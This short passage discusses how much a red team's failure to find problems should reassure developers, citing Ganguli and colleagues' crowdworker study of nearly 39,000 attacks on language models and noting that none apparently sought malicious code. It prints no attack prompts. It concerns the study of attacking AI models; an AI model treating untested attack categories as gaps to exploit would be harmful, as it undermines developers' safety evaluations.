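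When a red team finds nothing, how much that should reassure the developer depends on what the team tried. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attacks, but nobody seems to have asked for malicious code, so the attacks are no evidence that the models would have refused to write it.
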